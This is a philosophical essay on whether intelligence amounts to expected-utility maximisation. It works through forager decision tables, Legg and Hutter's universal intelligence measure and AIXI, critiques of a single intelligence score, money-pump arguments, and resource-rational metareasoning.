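# Instrumental Rationality and General Intelligence: Is Expected-Utility Maximisation Only One Part of Intelligence?

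## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Philosophers and economists usually make the idea precise with expected-utility theory. On this theory, a rational agent weights the value it places on each possible result of an action by that result's probability, then picks the action with the highest total. Some researchers go further and define intelligence itself as being good at getting what one wants. Others think this describes only one component of intelligence. People also monitor their own thinking, decide that they have been working on the wrong problem, and give up goals they once had. They do much of this with the help of their bodies, their tools and each other.

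The philosopher Vincent Müller (2022), in *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, a talk he gave on 14 January, asked of human beings, "What makes us so successful?" He listed four candidates. One is instrumental intelligence, which he defined as the rational choice of the action with the highest subjective expected utility. Another is embodied intelligence, the view that the human body is part of the cognitive system and so part of the explanation. He made the same suggestion about human culture and artefacts, calling this extended and embedded intelligence. The remaining candidate is general intelligence with metacognition, which includes four abilities: taking a wider view of a problem, defining problems, having goals that matter to oneself, and reflecting on those goals. Müller calls this reflection normative metacognition, or ethics, and offers it as his own answer.

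The candidates don't exclude one another, so what matters is how much each contributes. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) ask nearly the same question as Müller, and their examples of human success are living in almost every major ecosystem, making vaccines and flying around the world. Explaining this success is different from saying what intelligence is. Grasping hands may have contributed a lot to it without being part of intelligence, and an ability might be part of intelligence but have contributed very little. Müller's question combines the two issues, but an argument that settles one may leave the other open.

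### A choice between two patches

Suppose a forager has time to visit only one of two patches. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she will find 10 units of food in patch A, and otherwise she will find none. Patch B will give her 5 units for certain.

| | Patch A has food (0.6) | Patch A is bare (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to patch A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Go to patch B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

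The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world that she cannot control, and the cells hold the outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent values it. In the table, utility simply equals units of food. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, gives the standard formula, which for an act *a* and states *s* comes to

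$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where *p(s)* is the probability of the state and *u(a,s)* the utility of what the act leads to in that state. For patch A this is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. For patch B it is 5 whatever happens. An expected-utility maximiser goes to patch A, and would go on preferring it until her probability of finding food there fell to one half.

That probability is subjective, meaning that it is her own degree of belief that something is or will be the case, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A second forager who saw birds stripping patch A yesterday may put the number at 0.2. For him, patch A has an expected utility of 2, so he should go to B. The formula also allows other readings of *p*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, *p* could instead be an objective chance or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants.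 But the subjective reading is common among decision theorists, and Müller had it in mind.

The assumption that utility equals food is much less safe. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that each further unit of a good is worth less to a person the more of it she already has. Say 5 units are enough to keep the forager going until tomorrow, and the next 5 are merely pleasant. We might then give 0 units a utility of 0, 5 units a utility of 9, and 10 units a utility of 10. Patch A still has an expected utility of 6, but patch B now has 9, so she should take the certain meal. She still likes 10 units best and none least. Her decision reversed only because the gaps between the utilities changed.

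The gaps between utilities therefore need a meaning, and most decision theorists today take utility as a measure of preference, including preference between gambles. On that reading, if 5 units have a utility of 9 on this scale, the forager would be just as happy with 5 units for certain as with a 0.9 chance of 10 units and a 0.1 chance of nothing. The choice of zero point and unit is arbitrary. If we double every utility in the original table and add 3, the expected utilities of the two patches become 15 and 13, and patch A's is still higher.

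Utility on this account is a numerical scale that describes the forager's preferences, not something in her head, and she may not know that her preferences fit any such scale. Maximising it doesn't make her selfish. If she most wants her child to eat, that outcome gets the highest number.

### Part of rationality, or all of it

The definition at the top of this section comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Nearly everyone agrees that taking suitable means to one's ends is an important part of practical rationality, the rationality of action, but philosophers dispute whether it is the whole. *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes two meanings of the question "What would it be rational to do?" The question can mean "Which action fits the agent's other attitudes?" or "What does the agent have reason to do?" The entry gives the example of a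 madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his intentions and beliefs fit together. Philosophers disagree about whether he has any reason to press it, because they disagree about whether reasons for action come from what a person wants or from what is worth wanting.

Expected-utility theory concerns fit. Thoma notes that it rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe the content of anyone's ends. For example, it allows someone to want to starve, but not to prefer patch A to patch B, B to C, and C to A, because no assignment of numbers could represent those preferences together. Thoma says that anyone who believes some ends are irrational in themselves must therefore regard the theory as incomplete. The forager's table shows this gap, since the utilities are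 entered at the start and no step of the calculation checks them.

### What "intelligence is expected-utility maximisation" can mean

People who say that intelligence is expected-utility maximisation may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for and against each is quite different.

On what I will call, for want of better names, the measure claim, achieving goals is the measure of intelligence.

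An agent is more intelligent the better it achieves its goals across many kinds of environments, a definition similar to one the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The norm claim is that a rational agent ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and values. The process claim is that intelligent systems work by computing expected utilities, in brains or in circuits, and acting on the result.

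A forager can satisfy the norm and still do badly on the measure. Suppose she believes that patch A has food with probability 0.6, but the true frequency is 0.2. Every morning she makes the best choice given her beliefs and values, yet she brings home an average of 2 units a day when she could have had 5.

She can also do well on the measure without calculating. She might go wherever her mother used to go. If this habit leads her to the patches a maximiser would have picked, she acts as if she maximised expected utility, and an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell that she isn't calculating. So one can accept the measure claim and reject the process claim, because the measure doesn't cover how she gets her results.

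A stronger reason is that computing expected utilities can make results worse. The forager's table has two rows and two columns. A realistic one would need entries for the weather, predators, rivals who may have got there first, and the effect of hunger today on her chances tomorrow. Thoma observes that a table with everything the agent cares about would be enormous for any real decision, so expected-utility theory could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad procedure for making them. This would be the case if people estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with simple rules of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, wanted an account of rational behaviour that organisms could manage with the information and computing power they have. A forager who spends the morning filling in her table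 loses half a day's food, so by the measure claim itself she would have been more intelligent to follow the rule of thumb.

Engineers can build a machine that computes expected utilities, and the process claim is true of that machine. But it doesn't follow from the claim being true of some intelligent systems that it is true of all of them.

The norm claim survives these points because it concerns how agents should choose. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, stress that people often don't choose as the theory recommends, so it is of little use for predicting what they do. This is evidence against the view that people accurately calculate expected utility, but not against the claim that they should maximise it. Critics of the norm argue that some goods can't be compared on a common scale, or that some beliefs are too vague to be represented by a single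 number. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on rivals to expected utility, sorts such critics by whether they reject the utility function, the probability function or the rule that combines them.

The long dispute over human rationality seems to come partly, though probably not wholly, from a failure to keep these claims apart. Hortal, in *Rationality wars*, traces the disagreement between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gerd Gigerenzer to the different demands that disciplines make on the concept of rationality. Kahneman judges people by a logical standard, while Gigerenzer asks how well their thinking suits their surroundings. Evidence that people use rules of thumb weakens only the process claim. To show that instrumental rationality is just one part of intelligence, a critic has to find a part of intelligence that neither the measure nor the norm covers.

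### Thinking about thinking, and thinking with things

Metacognition, which means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, is the obvious place to look. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues distinguish strategies for managing a problem from metacognitive strategies, which manage those strategies. They count intellectual humility as metacognitive. The forager uses metacognition when she notices that her estimate of 0.6 rests on a single visit last spring and decides to ask someone before setting out.

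In that example the forager's metacognition serves a goal she already has, getting food, so a defender of the instrumental view can accept it as one more means. Normative metacognition is harder for the defender to explain. If the forager asks whether she should be gathering food at all this morning when her neighbour is ill, she is reflecting on which goals she should have, and nothing in the table seems to help her do that. The defender may answer that she already cares about her neighbour and left this out when she wrote down her utilities.

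Embodied cognition is the thesis that the body beyond the brain plays an essential part in cognition. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, gives the example of touch. We have to press or lift a thing to find out how soft or heavy it is, and that movement is part of perceiving it. He also notes that some authors mean the thesis as an empirical claim about humans, while others mean it as an analysis of what any cognition must be, which is a much stronger claim.

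Extended cognition is the thesis that tools and other things outside the body can be parts of a cognitive process. Suppose the forager cuts a notch in a stick for every patch she has emptied. On the extended view, the stick is part of her remembering, while an opponent would say that she remembers with her brain and consults a stick. Müller's list pairs "extended" with "embedded", which is the weaker claim that thinking takes place in, and depends on, an environment that includes other agents.

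### Two uses of "general intelligence"

Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching given goals, from general intelligence like that of humans. General intelligence includes redefining the problem and reflecting on the goals. They drew the distinction to criticise a well-known argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, but it applies to any agent. They also allow that general intelligence may include instrumental intelligence. On that reading, the forager who compares the patches well is using only part of her general intelligence.

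Psychologists use almost the same words for something else. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. The g factor is the common factor that researchers extract statistically from such scores. The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because Müller's slides describe general intelligence as "general cognitive ability", a phrase many psychologists use for the g factor, and partly because he and Cannon mark their general sense of "intelligence" with a subscript *g*.

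The g factor describes how people differ from one another. If every adult could question a goal equally well, this ability would therefore add nothing to the g factor, but it could still be a large part of what Müller and Cannon mean by general intelligence. Mental tests also tend to set the problem and fix what counts as a right answer. A person who decides that the test is not worth her time may be showing general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, but she will get a very low score.

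## The view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals

The best-known exact version of the measure claim comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, have in common. Typically, the definitions describe someone who is dealing with a situation outside herself, is trying to succeed at something, and can't know beforehand everything she will meet. From this Legg and Hutter drew their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

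Many other definitions list abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter agree that these matter, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a machine might get the same effect from abilities that no human has. A list of human abilities is a poor way to judge a fly or a robot, but we can still judge how well either achieves its goals. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives much the same account in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he says roughly that something is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived.

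The definition also leaves open what an agent should want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning, and distinguishes it from richer notions of rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in his sense. Bostrom uses this narrow concept because he wants to work out what a powerful system would do, and for that purpose its skill at getting results matters more than whether its goals make sense to us.

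Legg and Hutter say that consciousness, emotion and understanding matter to their definition only so far as they make a measurable difference to performance. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for a human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Many people feel that such a machine would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if it did well across a wide range of environments, they wouldn't care how. This answer suits their stated aim, which is to build powerful and flexible machines. Someone who wants to know what goes on in intelligent people could reasonably ask for a definition that excludes the table.

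### Scoring an agent in every computable environment

To express the definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for being right. If the coins are fair, exactly one lands heads half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a player who notices the bias and changes her guess will earn more than one who doesn't.

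The rewards represent the goal. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards from any one environment add up to no more than 1, and they write *V* for the total that an agent can expect from that environment. An agent's score combines its *V* in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, which includes games of chance as well as chess. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight.

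Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and defend this by pointing to ordinary intelligence tests. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Agents that use Occam's razor will tend to score better if simpler environments have more weight.

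The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*. The *K* of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low *K*, because a few lines of code can print a zero a trillion times. A long string without any pattern has a high *K*, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The *K* of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a three-bit program has a weight of 1/8. The score of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

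$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where *E* is the set of environments and μ stands for each of them in turn. In words, we multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results.

Specialised systems score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would get nearly the maximum reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards so far.

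The formula is also meant to reward good choices and discount luck. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but she doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter insist that "yes" was still the intelligent answer. Their formula gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe, and a rule with a deadly exception usually takes a longer program than the same rule without it.

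In any single environment, an agent can choose well given its beliefs and still get a poor result, like the forager whose estimate of patch A was wrong. Legg and Hutter's score averages an agent's results across environments, weighting each by 2^(−*K*). An agent that uses these weights as its initial subjective probabilities, and then maximises expected reward, gets the highest possible score.

That agent is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. It starts with all the programs that might be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter ones more weight. After each observation, it eliminates the programs that would have produced something different. It then calculates the total reward it can expect from each possible course of action according to the remaining programs, and takes the first step of the best course. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*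 (2012), Hutter points out that ordinary expected-utility theory doesn't specify the agent's starting probabilities, while AIXI's come from a formula.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general. Even if *K* were known, calculating the expected rewards would take far too long. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as more of a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. The score can't be computed either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say its major downside is that nobody can use it directly to evaluate real agents, so they looked for an approximation. Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against a definition, since mathematicians define randomness in a way that no finite set of tests can confirm and don't redefine it to suit the tests.

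In Legg and Hutter's framework, rewards come from outside the agent. This is a more serious limitation for the question of whether intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and gives rewards. They also say that the framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, since the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward for ever. The agent can therefore revise its plans and methods freely, but it never has to decide what is worth being rewarded for. Defenders of the instrumental view, such as Olle Häggström, who claims that all intelligence is instrumental, can reply that reflection on goals counts as intelligent whenever it improves performance. Critics hold that such reflection can be intelligent even when it does not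 improve performance by any standard fixed in advance.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

A made-up example has only two environments, a maze and a card game. The shortest program for the maze is one bit long and the shortest for the card game is three bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent X is good at mazes and agent Y is good at cards.

| | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score with maze 1/2, cards 1/8 | Score with maze 1/8, cards 1/2 |
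|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.5125 |

With the original weights, X scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4625, and Y scores 0.3625. If we swap the weights and leave both agents unchanged, Y leads by 0.5125 to 0.1625.

The swap matters because the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter define *K* using a reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. On a machine with a built-in command for shuffling cards, the card game might have the shorter program. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant number of bits. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of two bits multiplies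 or divides it by four, which was enough to put Y ahead.

Legg and Hutter knew that a change of reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people kept to simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be severe. They start with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Then they choose a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight and all others very little. If the policy is to do nothing, an AIXI built on that machine will do nothing, because it assigns a high probability to getting zero reward forever if it does anything else. Since it never departs from the policy, it never receives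 evidence against this belief. It departs only if the reward it expects from following the policy is close to zero.

If the score is calculated with the same odd machine, an agent that does nothing gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can also be locked into a bad policy, and if the policy is bad enough, AIXI will score close to the minimum when the score is calculated with an ordinary machine. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent has to predict a string of bits, one at a time. If the built-in policy gets only every third bit right, so will AIXI, while guessing by coin toss would get half of them right on average.

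Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and one might object that nobody would choose such a machine. But ruling them out on principle requires a definition of a natural machine, and they report that attempts to find one have failed. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate to and from a familiar one doesn't obviously rule them out either. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the odd machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the familiar one when the permitted shortfall from the top score is 0.01. Translation in the other direction is also short if the built-in policy is simple, and a policy of doing nothing is very simple.

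I think this result doesn't undermine the informal definition, because agents still differ in how well they achieve goals and in how many environments. But it refutes Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure involves no subjective criteria. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

For practical purposes, people already use different weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents that start with a lot of knowledge about Earth would do better here than AIXI, and that no one should want to ride in a car that AIXI is driving. Google's driving system would do much worse than AIXI in most other environments, but that matters little to us because we don't live in them.

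The range of environments also has a gap. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it treats itself as outside the world it acts on and assumes that nothing in that world can alter its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why AIXI can't correctly model a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself is too powerful to be part of one. This is a weakness in a theory of perfect intelligence, because much of what intelligent beings have to deal with is other beings about as intelligent as they are.

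### One quantity or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that intelligence is goal achievement but reject the idea of a single score. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and say that it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments gets broader. But they deny that there is a non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments, weight them, and combine the results into one number. If a researcher built such a scale, Model X, and a system scored 3.56 on it, then according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel there would always be another scale, Model Y, that was about equally plausible and gave a very different result.

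In the made-up case, this means reporting that X earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, and that Y earns 0.5 and 0.9, without adding up the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion by thinking about animals and people rather than by relying on Leike and Hutter's theorems. Humans do well in a narrow range of environments and would be helpless in the deep sea or in mid-air. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They think that if we call a chess program unintelligent because it can't find its way to city hall, a dolphin could call us unintelligent on much the same grounds.

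They caution against judging an AI system's overall ability from a single failure or success. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways people can't see. On a linear scale of intelligence, an error that no human would make seems to put the system far below us. On the nonlinear model, the error shows a blind spot, and humans have those too, as optical illusions demonstrate. Similarly, a high IQ test score is weak evidence of what else an AI system can do, even if humans who score well also tend to do well at other tasks.

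We can compare agents without choosing weights for the environments if we say that one agent is more intelligent than another when it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter also proved that, over the class of all computable environments, no policy ever beats another in this way, because for any policy there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternative. So without weights, and with no restriction on the environments, no agent is more intelligent than any other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by making intelligence relative to the goals and environments of interest, but then somebody has to say which ones are of interest.

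Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place Legg and Hutter among the realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many capacities with no common measure. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest, where animals do better to remember landmarks. Pluralists regard these as different abilities suited to different places, while realists regard them as different solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the ant has no such problem, and that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose afterwards.

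Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own problem. If every way of coping with one's surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and calling a species intelligent is uninformative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position seems to me more defensible because it treats breadth as a matter of degree. It supports the instrumental view's claim that intelligence is about achieving goals, but removes the exact measure that made that claim so attractive.

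### Why maximise, and why expected utility?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an agent with given goals should maximise the expected value of something. That assumption needs justification, because a forager might instead judge each option by its worst outcome, or minimise her chance of dying and consider food only to break ties.

The usual answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles, where a gamble gives each of several outcomes a certain probability and a sure thing is a gamble with only one outcome. The theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists them in a later version due to Peter Fishburn, and in plain words they are:

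- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. She is never simply unable to compare.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C. Then she will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and she will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.
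- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, when she gets the same thing, C, the other 70 per cent of the time. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, even though none of the axioms involves adding or multiplying. So anyone who rejects expected utility has to reject at least one of them, and each sounds reasonable on its own.

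Some philosophers and economists look to money pumps for a stronger defence than "sounds reasonable". A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is happy to make one by one, but that is certain to leave her worse off. Suppose Ann prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, which breaks transitivity. She starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple. She ends up with the same apple and three pence less. Since her preferences haven't changed, the trader can repeat the cycle and take another three pence each time.

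A similar argument supports completeness, though it is less convincing. Suppose Ann can't compare a holiday in Norway with a holiday in Peru, even if we add £10 to the Norwegian holiday. She starts with Norway plus £10. As she has no preference either way, she may swap it for Peru. She may then swap Peru for Norway without the £10, which she likes less than what she started with. But Ann could avoid this by resolving never to accept anything worse than what she has already given up, and she can do this without deciding which country she prefers. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness works when the aim is to model how AI will behave, but he notes that Elliott Thornley has argued the opposite.

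An agent who violates continuity can't be money-pumped for doing so. Consider a forager who puts minimising her chance of death above everything else. She would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of death, a 1 per cent risk, or even a risk of one in a billion. Many people will find that excessive, but she gets something she wants for each penny, so no sequence of trades guarantees her a loss. Her preferences don't fit any ordinary utility function, because no finite number for death could be low enough. Bales emphasises that this leaves a gap in the money-pump case for expected utility.

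### Does avoiding exploitation require maximising?

Bales mainly examines the prediction that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. Some writers on AI have argued that they will, because others could exploit them if they didn't, and competent systems won't be exploitable. Besides the gap at continuity, Bales finds two problems with this argument, neither of which depends on the systems being artificial.

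Immunity to money pumps may not be worth the effort. Ann loses money only if she meets a trader who knows her preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the fruit. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect against the ways people usually exploit each other, such as lying, threatening, or knowing more about the stock market. Effort spent on making preferences consistent could go into learning about the stock market instead. Calculating expected utilities in detail is also computationally intractable.

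Bales finds some support in successful institutions. Company boards face stiff competition, and many of them decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have transitive preferences, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, just like Ann with her fruit. Companies still vote, so either the danger from such cycles is small in practice or voting has advantages that outweigh it. Bales admits that this evidence is only suggestive, and I would add that a board has laws, minutes and a chairman to stop anyone from leading it through such a cycle.

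If he is right, achieving goals well and satisfying the axioms are less closely connected than they seemed. By the measure claim, an agent with a few cycles in its preferences could be more intelligent than a perfectly consistent one, if nobody is around to exploit the cycles and the agent has used the effort it saved by not removing them to learn something useful.

The other problem is that the claim that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility may be empty. An observer who sees only Ann's trades could say that she wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and that each swap was worth more than a penny to her. On this description her preferences are not cyclical, and she got what she wanted at every step. We can do the same for any behaviour by inventing a utility function that gives a positive number to doing exactly that and zero to everything else.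 So learning that an agent maximises some utility function tells us nothing about what it will do, unless we already know something about what it values.

The money pump argument depends on the same knowledge. It shows Ann to be foolish only if an apple at three o'clock is, for her, the same outcome as an apple at noon. The four axioms don't settle whether it is, because they don't specify which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. That judgement has to come from outside the theory.

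Bales still recommends expected-utility theory as one model among several. He expects that pressure to make AI systems competent will push them some way towards behaving as the theory describes, particularly where exploitation is a real risk. He disputes a claim about how systems will behave, so his argument leaves open whether someone who violates the axioms is irrational.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then searched for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. Larger and more capable models' answers fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. The value these models placed on a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This is some evidence for the push that Bales describes, and against another possibility he raises, that greater intelligence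 brings more exploitable preferences, as a comparison between people and many other animals might suggest.

The researchers fixed the descriptions of the outcomes in advance, so the test, unlike the story about Ann's timetable, could have detected a cycle in the answers. But it is a weak test of completeness, because a model that has to pick one of two options can't reply that it is unable to compare them, and a split vote over many repetitions looks the same whether the model is indifferent or has no settled preference. The test also doesn't show how a model would act. A model could rank hypothetical outcomes very consistently and then, when given a task, do nothing to bring about the ones it ranked highest.

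## The view that deciding how to think is also expected-utility maximisation

Bales's objection, that effort spent on making preferences consistent could go into learning about the stock market, compares the benefits of two uses of effort. Some defenders of expected utility generalise from such comparisons. They argue that thinking is an action that takes time and energy and has an uncertain result, so an agent can decide whether to think more by maximising expected utility, just as she does when choosing between two patches of food. On this view, metacognition needs no separate principle.

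People have imperfect memories, senses of limited resolution and brains of limited speed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, philosophers disagree about how far these limits should shape a theory of rationality. One view is that the ideal is to choose as an unlimited reasoner would, and that people fall short of it. Another view builds the limits into the ideal, so that a person who stops thinking at the right moment has made no mistake.

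### From "good enough" to the best use of limited time

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 and 1956 that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the limited mind that uses it. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who can choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble she looks at pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without examining the other five.

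Choosing how to satisfice is a maximisation problem, even though satisficing looks like an alternative to maximising. The best threshold for "good enough" depends on how much time or effort further searching would take and what it would be likely to find. Lieder and Griffiths report that Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that, for certain problems in which information takes time or effort to gather, satisficing with an adjustable threshold is a limited agent's best strategy.

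The statistician I. J. Good used "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of thinking, which type I ignores. Computer scientists needed something similar, because a chess program has to move before its clock runs out. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of a program's search as an action, and asked whether its likely effect on the choice of move was worth the time. An exact answer usually took too much computation, so they estimated what one more step would be worth if the program had to move straight afterwards.

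This approach is called rational metareasoning. Bounded optimality, a related idea from the 1990s, applies to whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Every machine has such a program, whereas no computer can run AIXI.

Psychologists then applied the idea to people and called it resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation when deciding. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, thinks it explains why psychologists tend to see people as error-prone decision-makers while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve with one brain. In his view, a brain with little computing power has to use shortcuts that sometimes fail, but it also has to be very good at deciding where to use the power it has.

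### What a thought is worth

The value of a computation is the expected utility of the choice made after it, minus the expected utility of choosing now, minus the computation's cost. For a computation *c* and acts *a*,

$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a EU(a \mid \text{result of } c)\big] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is an average over the possible results, because the agent doesn't know the result until she has done the computation.

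With the original numbers, if the forager chooses now, she goes to patch A, for an expected utility of 6. Suppose that she could first recall last season's harvest, which would settle whether A has food but use up time worth 0.5 units. With probability 0.6, she will conclude that A has food, go there and get 10 units. Otherwise she will go to B and get 5. Thinking first therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 7.5, which is 1.5 more than choosing now.

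The gain comes entirely from the mornings when she changes her mind. On four mornings in ten, she goes to B and gets 5 units instead of finding nothing at A, an average gain of 2 units a morning. If she had started out 0.95 sure of patch A, recalling would have changed her choice on only one morning in twenty, for an average gain of 0.25 units. That is less than she loses by recalling, so she should set off at once.

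Memory is rarely so reliable. The next table shows the value of recalling if her memory is right only some of the time, whether or not patch A has food.

| How often her memory is right | Expected utility after recalling, before the cost | Net gain over choosing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 6.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | −0.5 |

A memory that is right 60 per cent of the time is useless to her here, because even if she remembers A as bare, her probability of finding food there falls only to one half, which makes the patches equally good. So she needs to know how reliable her memory is. That is metacognition by anyone's definition, but the calculation treats her memory's reliability as just another probability.

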